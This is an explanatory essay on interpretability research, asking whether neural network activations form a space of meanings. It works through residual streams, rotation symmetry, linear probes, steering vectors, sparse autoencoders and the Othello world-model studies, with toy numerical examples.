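# Do neural network activations form a space of meanings, and can their meaning be known in advance?

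## What is an activation space, and what would make it a well-behaved space of meanings?

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another through many intermediate lists, called activations. The input may be a photograph or a sentence in numerical form, and the output a label or a guess at the next word. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until the outputs are good, but nobody decides what the activations will contain. A list of numbers is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, so we can ask whether similar inputs land close together, and whether a step in some fixed direction always changes the meaning in the same way. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, have found enough of this regularity that many of them treat the space as a space of meanings. Whether that description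 holds, and whether anyone can know what a point means before running the network on examples, depends a good deal on which properties we require of such a space.

### From an input to an activation

In the simplest kind of network, a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and replaces any negative total with zero. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, x and y, and computes x − y and 2x + y. For the input (1, 2) the totals are −1 and 4, so the activation is (0, 4). The next layer takes (0, 4) as its input and applies different weights. A layer's activation space is the vector space that contains all its possible activations. For this layer it is a plane, and most of the plane stays empty because the layer never outputs a negative number.

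Real layers use hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the same idea applies. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) treats any layer as dividing the network into two parts. The first part maps inputs to points, and the second maps those points to outputs. The second part never receives the original photograph or sentence, so any information it uses about them must be in the point. This is the basic reason to look for meaning in activations.

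Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, which work on tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer starts from its embedding, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The row for a token supplies the starting vector at that token's position in the text, and each layer then adds two more vectors to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions. The other comes from a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position by itself, much as the toy layer above does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer ℓ as

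$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding row. (They leave out a normalisation step, which rescales the vector along the way.) This running total is the residual stream. The token "bank" starts from the same row in a sentence about loans and in one about rivers, and what the layers add has to pull the two apart. Guda, in *Content based privilege transformer residual streams*, compares 18 models whose streams are between 2,880 and 8,192 numbers wide. There is one such vector per token per layer, so a twenty-token sentence leaves 800 of them in a model with forty layers.

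The model ends with the unembedding, a second table with a row for each token. To score each possible next token, the model multiplies that token's row by the last activation, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then turns the scores into probabilities proportional to their exponentials. If the last activation is (2, 1), a token with the row (1, 0) scores 2 and a token with the row (0, 1) scores 1, so the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second.

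"Embedding" also has looser uses. *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* (Veitch, 2023) uses the word for the model's final encoding of the whole prompt, at the opposite end of the network from the lookup table.

### Two senses of "vector space"

Activations form a vector space in the sense that one can add and scale them. That alone doesn't make it a space of meanings, since one can also add two telephone numbers and get a meaningless sum. The interesting claim is that adding and scaling activations correspond to changes in meaning, for example that there is a vector which, added to the activation for an English sentence, gives the activation for the same sentence in French.

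*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the fact that a transformer's layers add vectors to the residual stream tells us almost nothing about whether the network behaves linearly. If someone adds a vector v at one layer, the later layers don't simply pass v along but respond nonlinearly to the changed input. In the toy layer, for example, adding (3, 0) to the input (1, 2) changes the activation by (2, 6), but adding (3, 0) again changes it by (3, 6). The note also observes that even a network without a residual stream can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight one on the latest layer and zero on the rest. If that counted as linearity, every network would be linear. A residual stream may well make additive behaviour easier to learn, as the note grants, but we have to test trained models to find out whether they behave this way, because the architecture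 alone can't show it.

Veitch separates three versions of the interesting claim that researchers had treated as one: the difference between "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman"; a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates predicts whether the output will be English or French; and adding a suitable vector changes one attribute of the output and leaves the others alone. A model with one of these properties does not obviously have the other two. All three contribute to the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features (properties of the input, such as being in French) as directions in activation space. The hypothesis has a strong form, which covers all features, and a weak form, which covers some.

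### Six properties of a well-behaved space

The activation space of a network with only two numbers per activation could be drawn on a sheet of paper. If that sheet were a well-behaved space of meanings, six things would be true of it.

1. A concept has a consistent direction. Draw a dot for each of several English sentences and another for its French translation. If the arrow from the English dot to the French one is (3, 0) every time, wherever it starts, then "French" has a direction, and the direction is rightward. If the arrows point every which way, the network may still distinguish the two languages, but no single direction does the work.

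2. Concepts combine by addition. Suppose the arrow (0, 2) turns casual sentences into formal ones. Then the step from casual English to formal French should be (3, 2). Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write the general rule as a sum, with one vector for each concept present, and they point out what a plain sum loses. The vectors for 2, 1 and 7 add up to the same point in any order, so the sum cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. One could make "7 in third place" a concept of its own. But that requires a separate vector for every pairing of an item with a place, and for the words and grammatical slots of a natural language the number of pairings gets out of hand.

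3. Length along a direction measures degree. Let upward mean hotter, and put "warm" at height 1, "hot" at 2 and "scalding" at 3. In Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks*, a post from an interpretability company, this is part of what "linear" means: the direction is the concept and the distance along it is the intensity. A more modest version asks only that higher dots be hotter, with no promise about equal steps.

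4. Distances and angles track similarity. Put "dog" one step to the right of "cat" and "car" two steps above it, so that the dog is the nearer neighbour, as it should be. Now stretch the sheet to three times its width. The dog is three steps away and the car still two. Yet arrows that agreed before the stretching still agree, and sums still come out right, so a space can have the first two properties while its distances mean nothing. Lengths and angles depend on a choice of ruler, the inner product, and Veitch notes that it is far from clear which one to use.

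5. A direction keeps its meaning across contexts. This looks like the first property, but it runs the other way. There, every change of language had to produce the same arrow; here, every drawing of the arrow has to produce a change of language, and only that. Suppose the lower half of the sheet holds recipes, all of them in English, and that a step to the right down there makes a recipe longer. Every pair of translations on the sheet still agrees on its arrow, and the direction nonetheless means two things.

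6. Every point has a meaning, including points that no input produces. Imagine that all the texts in the world land in two small blots on the sheet, and put a pencil on the blank paper between them. What does that point mean? The later layers will compute an output from it, since they accept any vector, so it certainly has an effect. Whether it has a meaning is less clear. Real spaces are likely to be mostly blank paper. Maiorca gives the comparison of a small colour photograph, 256 pixels square, which is a point in a space of 196,608 dimensions of which natural photographs fill a minute part.

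Different uses need different properties from this list. Detecting French text may require only the first. Making a model write French by adding a vector also relies on the fifth, and on something like the sixth if the addition moves the activation to a point that no text would produce. Researchers often take a few of the six as working assumptions. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* describes two common ones: that a single number captures how much of a feature is present, and that projecting the activation onto a fixed vector approximately recovers that number.

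None of the six tests requires the meanings to be human concepts. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and they allow for concepts that have no natural human description. So a direction might pass every test even if researchers can't briefly describe what it means.

### Why the residual stream has no privileged axes

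In the residual stream, there is little reason to expect each number in an activation to stand for a different thing. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that every part of a transformer reads the stream through one matrix of weights and writes to it through another, and these matrices can absorb a change of coordinates.

The algebra is short. An MLP has the form

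$$F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ reads from the stream, σ is the nonlinear step (in the toy layer, replacing negatives with zero) and $W_{\text{out}}$ writes back. Let Q be a rotation, and turn the whole stream by it, so that x becomes Qx. To compensate, replace $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^{-1}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$. The new MLP computes

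$$Q\,W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,Q^{-1}Q\,x) = Q\,F(x)$$

The rotation cancels before the nonlinear step, so that step receives exactly the same numbers as before. Its output is then rotated by Q, like everything else in the stream, and added back. The same method works for attention. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, stresses that the same rotation must be used in the embedding, all the layers and the unembedding. If it is, the new network assigns the same probabilities as the old one to every text.

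On the sheet of paper, a quarter turn moves the arrow for French from (3, 0) to (0, 3). The first coordinate no longer tracks the language, and no test of the network's behaviour could detect the change.

The argument fails inside an MLP because the nonlinear step acts on each number separately. In the toy layer, that step turned the totals (−1, 4) into (0, 4). If we rotate the totals by a quarter turn first, they become (−4, −1), which the step turns into (0, 0). If we rotate after the step instead, (0, 4) becomes (−4, 0). The results differ, so the choice of axes matters. Barez and colleagues call such axes privileged, and a single coordinate there has some chance of standing for a concept.

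The residual stream also has a few small exceptions, which come from normalisation. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one common kind of normalisation subtracts the average of all the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which they are all equal. Another kind multiplies each coordinate by its own factor. According to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), distinct factors leave only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates free, but folding the factors into the neighbouring weights beforehand restores the full freedom to rotate.

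Trained models are also a little less symmetrical than the algebra allows. Elhage and colleagues discussed certain coordinates with values up to twenty times larger than any other. They tentatively attributed these to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its adjustments weight by weight, and Caples and Neuhaus later concluded in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* that Adam was the cause. An oversized coordinate reflects how the model was trained and is not evidence that the coordinate means anything.

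### Labelling afterwards and stating in advance

Goodfire describes a typical way to find a direction. Researchers average the activations for several true statements, do the same for several similar but false ones, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a candidate for "truthfulness". This label is post hoc because its meaning comes from inputs that the researchers picked and ran. It remains post hoc even if it leads to successful predictions about new statements, though such predictions are good evidence that the label is correct.

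In an a priori assignment, someone states what a vector means before observing which inputs activate it or how it affects the output. The statement must be definite enough that later tests could refute it. Some such statements are much more ambitious than others, as the words "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" can illustrate.

One could predict only that a structure exists, such as a direction somewhere in the activation space that separates the hot words from the cold ones. That prediction could fail, but it gives a researcher almost no information about where to look.

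A bolder prediction would describe shape, for example that the four words will lie in order along a line, with "cool" and "warm" closer together than "cold" and "hot". Zhang and McCoy aim for this and somewhat more. They ask for an equation precise enough that one could construct a network's representations without using the network. Their own equation specifies the form of the representation, but they get the particular vectors by fitting the equation to the network's activations.

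The boldest goal is to predict which vector carries which meaning, so that a researcher given (0.6, 0.8) from an unfamiliar model could tell that it means heat. The rotation argument explains why this is much harder than predicting shape. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so a claim about shape holds for every rotated copy of a network or for none of them, but the coordinates of "hot" differ from copy to copy. Maiorca draws the same distinction between intrinsic geometry, which the data and the task might determine, and extrinsic coordinates, which depend on accidents of training. In his example, two image models are equally accurate, but one represents "fluffy Persian cat" as a point with 512 coordinates beginning 0.82, −0.34, 0.91, and the other as a point with 2,048 coordinates beginning −0.47, 0.65, −0.23.

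A theory that starts only from the training text, or only from a model's behaviour, therefore cannot specify the vector. It needs a fixed reference in the particular network. The unembedding could serve as one, because its rows correspond to known tokens. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) makes the related point that rotating the residual stream changes nothing unless some component, such as a frozen unembedding, cannot rotate with it.

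A small sample of activations with known inputs might also be enough to work out what other activations mean. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers of the same architecture, trained separately, compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream, and that a single batch of activations is enough to learn the rotation. If this hypothesis were right, a researcher who already understood one model could observe a few activations from another and then state in advance what many of its remaining directions mean. This would require a well-understood model of the same architecture.

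## Do directions in the space match concepts?

Researchers test this in three ways, one for each version of the linearity claim that Veitch distinguished. They compare the vectors between pairs of words, fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of coordinates, or steer the model by adding a vector to an activation.

### Analogies between word vectors

The oldest results concern word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found the king–queen parallel in a neural language model. To test for it, one can complete "man is to king as woman is to ..." by computing king − man + woman and picking the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result. If "man" is (1, 0), "woman" is (1, 2) and "king" is (4, 1), the result is (4, 3), and the test succeeds if the vector for "queen" is at a smaller angle to (4, 3) than any other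 word's vector.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how much analogy results depended on the questions in the test. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, got 75% right on one analogy test but under 30% on BATS, a larger test that Gladkova and colleagues introduced in 2016. So a high score on one collection of relations is weak evidence that word vectors will do well on another relation.

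Results for transformers are similarly uneven. One study in the survey found consistent directions in Llama-2-7B for gender, translation, plurality and the relation between a country and its capital, but none for the relation between a part and its whole. Merullo and colleagues found linear structure in two other models for relations whose words often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive.

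### From labelled activations to a direction

Most current work starts from labelled activations instead of word pairs. The simplest method is difference-in-means, the subtraction of averages from Goodfire's truthfulness example.

Suppose two French sentences give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two English ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so the direction is

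$$w = (4,1) - (1,2) = (3,-1)$$

To classify a new sentence with activation (4, 2), the probe multiplies the activation by w entry by entry and adds the results, which gives 3×4 − 1×2 = 10. The natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages, (2.5, 1.5), which is 3×2.5 − 1×1.5 = 6. Since 10 is more than 6, the probe classifies the sentence as French.

The same vector, w = (3, −1), can be used for steering. Adding it to the English activation (1, 3) gives (4, 2), the point we just classified as French. This alone doesn't show that the model will now write French, because adding w to any activation raises its score by 3² + (−1)² = 10, whatever the later layers do with the result. To find out, we have to run those layers and look at the output.

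A trained probe instead gets its weights from a program that starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them until the weighted sums, converted to probabilities, match the labels as well as possible. After enough training on these four points, the probe ends up close to the weights (1, 0) with a threshold of 2, because both French points have a first coordinate above 2 and both English points have one below it. The weights (3, −1) also separate the languages perfectly, although they point in a different direction.

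The direction also depends on which sentences are used for comparison. If the English sentences had given (4, 3) and (4, 5), the difference in means would have been (0, −3), and the direction for "French" would not have involved the first coordinate.

### What a probe score shows

Barez and colleagues describe a boom in probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers looked for syntactic categories, semantic roles and even sentence length in activations. A more striking result came in 2024. Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 models the names of places, people and works, took the activation at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes to predict a location or a date. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model reached an R² of 0.91. (R² is 0 for a predictor that does no better than always giving the average answer, and 1 for a perfect one.)

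This looks like a map of the world inside a language model, but the names themselves may give away part of the answer. "Iowa's Dallas County" contains the state. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far one could get from spelling alone, by fitting a predictor to the short letter sequences in each name without using a language model at all. Garg calls this score the floor, and asks how much of the distance from the floor to a perfect score the probe covers:

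$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

For world places the floor is 0.61, so the share is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.77.

| What the probe predicts | Spelling alone (R²) | Probe on Llama-2-7B | Probe on Llama-2-70B | Share covered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, world | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Location, United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
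| Location, New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Date, historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Date, entertainment titles | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Date, news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

The world map survives the comparison and the map of New York does not. Place names there often contain a borough or a number, and a predictor that sees only the letters does about as well as the probe on the largest model. The raw scores for historical figures and entertainment titles are similar, but spelling explains much more of the first. (Garg suggests that the low floor for entertainment may come from the way the data were split, since no creator appears in both the training and the test set.)

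Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that true and false statements separate along a direction in Llama-2. Garg's reanalysis of truth probes gives mixed evidence. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, the wording alone gives 97 to 99% accuracy, so a high probe score on those shows very little. But wording can't explain why probes fitted to the number statements also judged Spanish–English translations correctly 97% of the time, since a wording-based predictor fitted to the same statements managed only 49%, about chance.

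Other transfers failed. A probe fitted only to statements about cities and tested on the same statements with "not" inserted scored 75% on the 13-billion-parameter model and 37% on the 70-billion-parameter one. A score of 37% is worse than guessing, so that direction did not simply track truth. Fitting the probe to both the plain and the negated city statements fixed the problem, and it then scored 96% and 99% on negated translations. The label "truth" was misleading for the first direction but reasonable for the second, only because the researchers chose different examples to fit the probe.

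In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94 to 98% accuracy. A predictor that uses only the words of the conversation is 92 to 98% accurate. The conversations were role-plays designed to reveal these attributes, so Garg concludes that the probes' scores don't show whether the model represents them.

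Even if a probe beats every such baseline, the model may not use the information the probe finds. If the next layer used only the second coordinate of the four toy points, the probe with weights (1, 0) would still separate French from English perfectly, but changing the first coordinate would not affect the output.

Lee, Canby and colleagues think that much of the literature conflates the formation of a representation, the step from input to activation, with its use, the step from activation to output. A probe provides evidence about formation, but evidence about use requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes in the way the label predicts.

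### Changing the output

In the best-known intervention, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. One of these vectors was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers increased its contribution, the model brought up the bridge in its answers. The later layers therefore respond to that direction in the way its label suggests. But bringing up the bridge in every answer also made the model worse at answering, and we can't judge from one example how typical the result is.

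Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, ran the comparison on 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept they had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it. To test detection, they measured how often each method scored a text that contained the concept above one that did not, including some deliberately confusing texts that lacked it. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect detection 1. To test steering, they added the direction while the model answered ordinary instructions. A second language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so an answer that contains the concept but ignores the instruction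 scores zero.

The strength of the addition matters a lot, so Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept on half of the instructions and scored the best one on the other half. The main methods had these average scores:

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
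| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Word counts, without the model | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Asking in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Difference-in-means and the trained probe are equally good at detection, but the probe's directions steer less than half as well. This can happen because a direction that separates two groups need not point from one group's average to the other's. In the toy example, both (3, −1) and (1, 0) separate the French points from the English ones, but only (3, −1) moves the average English activation to the average French one. The layer also affects steering more than detection. In the smaller Gemma, difference-in-means has almost the same detection score at layers 10 and 20 (0.948 and 0.946), but its steering score falls from 0.297 to 0.178.

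We should not make too much of the high detection scores, since counting words gets 0.914. This is partly because a different language model wrote the texts that contained the concept, while Gemma itself wrote the others. Wu and colleagues note that the word-count method exploits statistical biases in generated text. The comparison texts also affect the directions. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) computes difference-in-means directions for AxBench concepts from 48 texts with each concept and 48 without it. All concepts in a genre share the same texts without the concept, and the resulting directions are very similar, with a median cosine of 0.73 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Much of each vector is therefore common to the whole genre rather than specific to the concept in its label.

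Prompting beat steering by a wide margin in the original comparison, and the result has held up. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) got a score of 1.079 with its own prompts on Gemma-2-9B, against 1.075 and 1.072 in the original. This is a serious mark against steering as a way to control a model, but it matters less for whether directions match concepts. If a direction changes the output as its label predicts, that is evidence that the model uses it, even if a prompt would have worked better.

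It is less certain that sparse autoencoders perform poorly. The 500 concepts were descriptions that an automatic labelling system had produced for sparse autoencoder features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad labels explain some of the poor results. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that such concepts are often very narrow. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the ranking and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

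*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) studied seven newer language models, including Gemma-3-27b, Qwen3-14b and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. It examined how an activation could keep track of word order, which is lost when concept vectors are simply added together. In the paper's equation, each word and each grammatical position has a vector, and the two combine by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. For example, a word vector (2, 1) and a position vector (1, 3) give the four products 2, 6, 1 and 3. The equation adds these products over all the words in the sentence, then applies one fixed linear map to turn the total into an activation.

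McCoy and colleagues then replaced the models' representations with the output of this equation, and the models behaved largely as before. They also edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject to the object, and the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The method also worked for combinations missing from its training data. When they fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it still gave the right representation for sentences with "scientist" as the subject.

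These edits directly test what the network uses, and they still consist of adding a vector. In an equation of this form, however, the vector that moves a word from subject to object is the product of the word's own vector and the difference between the two position vectors, so moving "clever" requires a different vector from moving "tall". The change follows a systematic rule, but no single direction represents moving from subject to object.

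### Black or white, mine or yours

A board game provides the clearest case, because researchers can check every claim about the board against the rules. In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move flips all the opposing discs it encloses in a straight line, so a disc can change colour many times. *Emergent World Representations* (the original Othello study of 2022) describes a small transformer trained to predict the next legal move from lists of moves alone. The researchers asked whether its activations nonetheless contained the state of each square (black, white or empty).

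Non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, recovered the board well, but linear probes did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, report that across eight successive points in the network, linear probes scored between 62.2% and 75.0% and non-linear probes scored up to 98.7%. Always guessing the most common state of a square at that stage of the game scores 61.8%. These results suggested that the model represents the board, but not linearly.

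Nanda and colleagues replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes on the same network then scored between 90.9% and 99.6%. Probes on a network with random weights never scored above 37%, so the structure came from training.

Simple algebra explains why the labels make such a difference. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when m × p is +1. If the activation holds m and p as two coordinates, the black discs lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the white ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These pairs are opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate black from white. A weighted sum can therefore recover m but not m × p, which a non-linear probe can compute.

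By Garg's reckoning, 75% accuracy for "black or white" is not even a partial success, because a predictor that knows which player placed each disc but never works out any flips gets 80% of the squares right. Garg's own linear probe got 74%. For "mine or yours", the same kind of predictor gets 81% and the linear probe gets 99%, so the probe recovers most of what the flips contribute.

Nanda and colleagues also showed that the model computes its moves from these directions. In 1,000 game positions, they picked a disc and added the "mine" or "yours" direction for its square at every layer, as though the disc now belonged to the other player. Then they compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction, to erase a disc, reduced it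 from 2.73 to 0.02.

The model may not always need them. From about the middle of the game onwards, the correct moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the model has some shortcut for crowded boards. Yet edits to late positions still worked, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suspect that several mechanisms operate at the same time.

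In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) confirmed both the 99% accuracy and the effect of the edits, including several edits at once. They also asked whether the directions are related. With 64 squares and three possible states, a set of linear probes has 192 directions, each fitted separately. Lee and colleagues instead built a probe that has one vector per square and one per state and multiplies them, much as McCoy and colleagues multiply words and positions. It also reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 adjustable numbers instead of 98,304. In a full-sized version, the directions it implied matched the separately fitted ones almost exactly. So each of the 192 directions has its own meaning, but they are better understood as combinations of a much smaller set of parts.

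### Naming the model, layer, feature and dataset

A researcher could have counted Othello as a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis in 2022 and as a confirmation of it in 2023. Lee, Canby and colleagues argue that the weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, cannot be falsified, because any feature that isn't a direction can be excluded from the "some". They counted 447 new papers in 2025 that used the term, many of which assumed the hypothesis to justify a linear method.

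Their remedy is to make every claim about one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. Writing h(x) for the activation at the chosen layer and f(x) for the true value of the feature, they call the feature linearly represented if some fixed matrix W and vector b satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\text{loss}\big(W h(x) + b,\ f(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

The linear reading's average error over the dataset is no more than a tolerance set in advance. A claim about use must also specify an intervention and the change in output it should cause.

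With a tolerance of 5% errors, "mine or yours" in Othello fails the definition at the first two of the eight points that Nanda and colleagues measured and meets it at the other six. "Black or white" fails at all eight. The two results no longer conflict, because they concern different features.

Claims about language models also have to specify the layer. The survey cites an experiment on a 28-layer model in which probing and steering both worked best at the fifteenth layer, whereas most of the theory about linear representations covers only the last layer. Extending the Othello result to another model took a new experiment. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for "mine or yours" succeeds even on an Othello transformer with a single layer.

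Whether a concept appears to be linearly represented can depend on the dataset. If we keep only the positions in which Black is to move, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. "Black or white" is then linearly represented, even though a linear probe for it fails on whole games at the same layers of the same network. A probe trained only on Black's turns would find an excellent direction for "black", but it would give the wrong answer for every disc when White is to move. The truth probe that failed on negated sentences may have gone wrong in a similar way.

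One of the definition's two gaps is the tolerance. If we had set it at 25%, "black or white" would have passed at the best layers with a score of 75%, even though a predictor that ignores the flips scores higher without looking inside the network. Garg recommends stating the baseline before looking at any probe scores, and the four-part claim seems to need that addition.

The other gap is harder to close. The definition gives us a way to test a feature, but no way to choose which feature to test. The activations had been available since the original study, but researchers found the linear structure only when they tried the right pair of labels, "mine" and "yours". In hindsight, a researcher could have predicted those labels from the rules of the game before recording any activations, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the player's and which are the opponent's, whatever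 their colours. Probes would then have tested the prediction. But the researcher could not have worked out from the rules which directions in the 512-dimensional space carried the information for a given square. To find those, Nanda and colleagues had to fit their probes to games with labelled boards.

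## Why would training produce linear structure?

The Othello network was trained only to predict moves, yet it developed directions for "mine" and "yours". If we could explain this, we might also know when to expect a direction in a network that nobody has examined. One of the two main candidate explanations starts from the training objective of language models, and the other starts from the architecture of transformers.

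### What follows from the softmax alone

The function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities is the softmax. If h(x) is the last activation for the prompt x, and $u_y$ is the row for token y in the unembedding, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(h(x)\cdot u_y\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(h(x)\cdot u_{y'}\big)}$$

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. When we divide one token's probability by another's, the sum at the bottom cancels:

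$$\log \frac{p(\text{queen} \mid x)}{p(\text{king} \mid x)} = h(x)\cdot\big(u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}\big)$$

The logarithm of the odds is therefore a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. As Veitch points out, this connects probes to steering vectors. The difference between the two rows, u_queen − u_king, is an exact linear probe for which of the two words will come next. Adding a vector s to the activation changes the log-odds by s · (u_queen − u_king) for every prompt. If "queen" has the row (1, 0), "king" has the row (0, 1) and the activation is (2, 1), the log-odds are 1 and the odds are about 2.7. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds to 2 and the odds to about 7.4.

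All of this holds for any unembedding, including a random one. It doesn't show that gender has a direction, because "man" and "woman" have a difference of their own, which could point anywhere. Training would have to make the two differences parallel.

### How training could make the differences parallel

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified kind of text, in which every possible next token stands for one combination of answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no concepts. A prompt settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal, but not its gender.

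They prove that the differences are parallel if a concept has the same odds after every prompt that leaves it open. Suppose that after both "The film is about a" and "In the photograph there is a", "queen" is twice as likely as "king" and "woman" is twice as likely as "man". The log-odds are then all 0.69. If the two prompts have the activations (1, 0) and (1, 1), a difference (a, b) must satisfy a = 0.69 and a + b = 0.69. The only solution is (0.69, 0), so both pairs of words have the same difference. With only the first prompt, b could be anything, so the theorem does not cover directions in which the activations of such prompts have no component.

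The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but it is unrealistic for ordinary text, where the odds of "woman" against "man" depend heavily on the topic. Jiang and colleagues also consider it too strict, and their main contribution is a second argument, based on prompts that determine the concept's value.

After a prompt that settles the gender as female, the probability of "king" should be close to zero. The softmax never gives exactly zero, so training can always reduce the error a little by making the difference between the rows longer. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) after female prompts and (−1, 1) after male ones, and let v be the difference between the rows for "queen" and "king". The part of the error that concerns gender is

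$$e^{-v\cdot(2,1)} + e^{\,v\cdot(-1,1)}$$

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves v in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Each step here adds some multiple of (2, 1) and some multiple of (1, −1), with more weight on whichever prompt the model currently predicts worse. Over many steps v turns towards (2, −1), which gives 3 with the female activation and −3 with the male one, so the model predicts both prompts equally well. The error for "woman" and "man" contains the same two activations, so the difference between their vectors also turns towards (2, −1), wherever it started.

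This toy version keeps the activations fixed. Jiang and colleagues also prove that if the activations are trained at the same time, from suitable starting values, the difference between the female and male activations lines up with v. The same vector can then be used both to read the concept and to change it.

The proofs cover only one concept at a time and only part of the real training loss. They also treat each activation as a list of numbers that training can adjust directly, but a real model computes its activations with a transformer that uses the same weights for every prompt. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen probabilities, so that the odds did not match across prompts. The differences for each concept were still almost parallel, with average cosines of at least 0.97.

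A test on a real model, Llama-2-7B, compared the average difference between the last activations for French and Spanish passages with differences between unembedding rows for 27 word-level concepts. The activation difference aligned better with related concepts than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. This is some support for the theory, though a partial alignment could have other causes.

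The simplified text also shows how a direction might depend on the training data. When Jiang and colleagues trained a model on a limited set of prompts in an example with three concepts, the second concept's direction changed depending on whether the first was present. Separating the two concepts took a wider range of prompts.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that training a model to predict the next token makes its representations approximately a linear transformation of the log-probabilities of concepts given the text. The approximation improves as the text determines the concepts more completely. If this is right, distance along the direction for "French" would measure how likely the text is to be French, rather than the intensity of the concept.

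### Does the architecture require linear structure?

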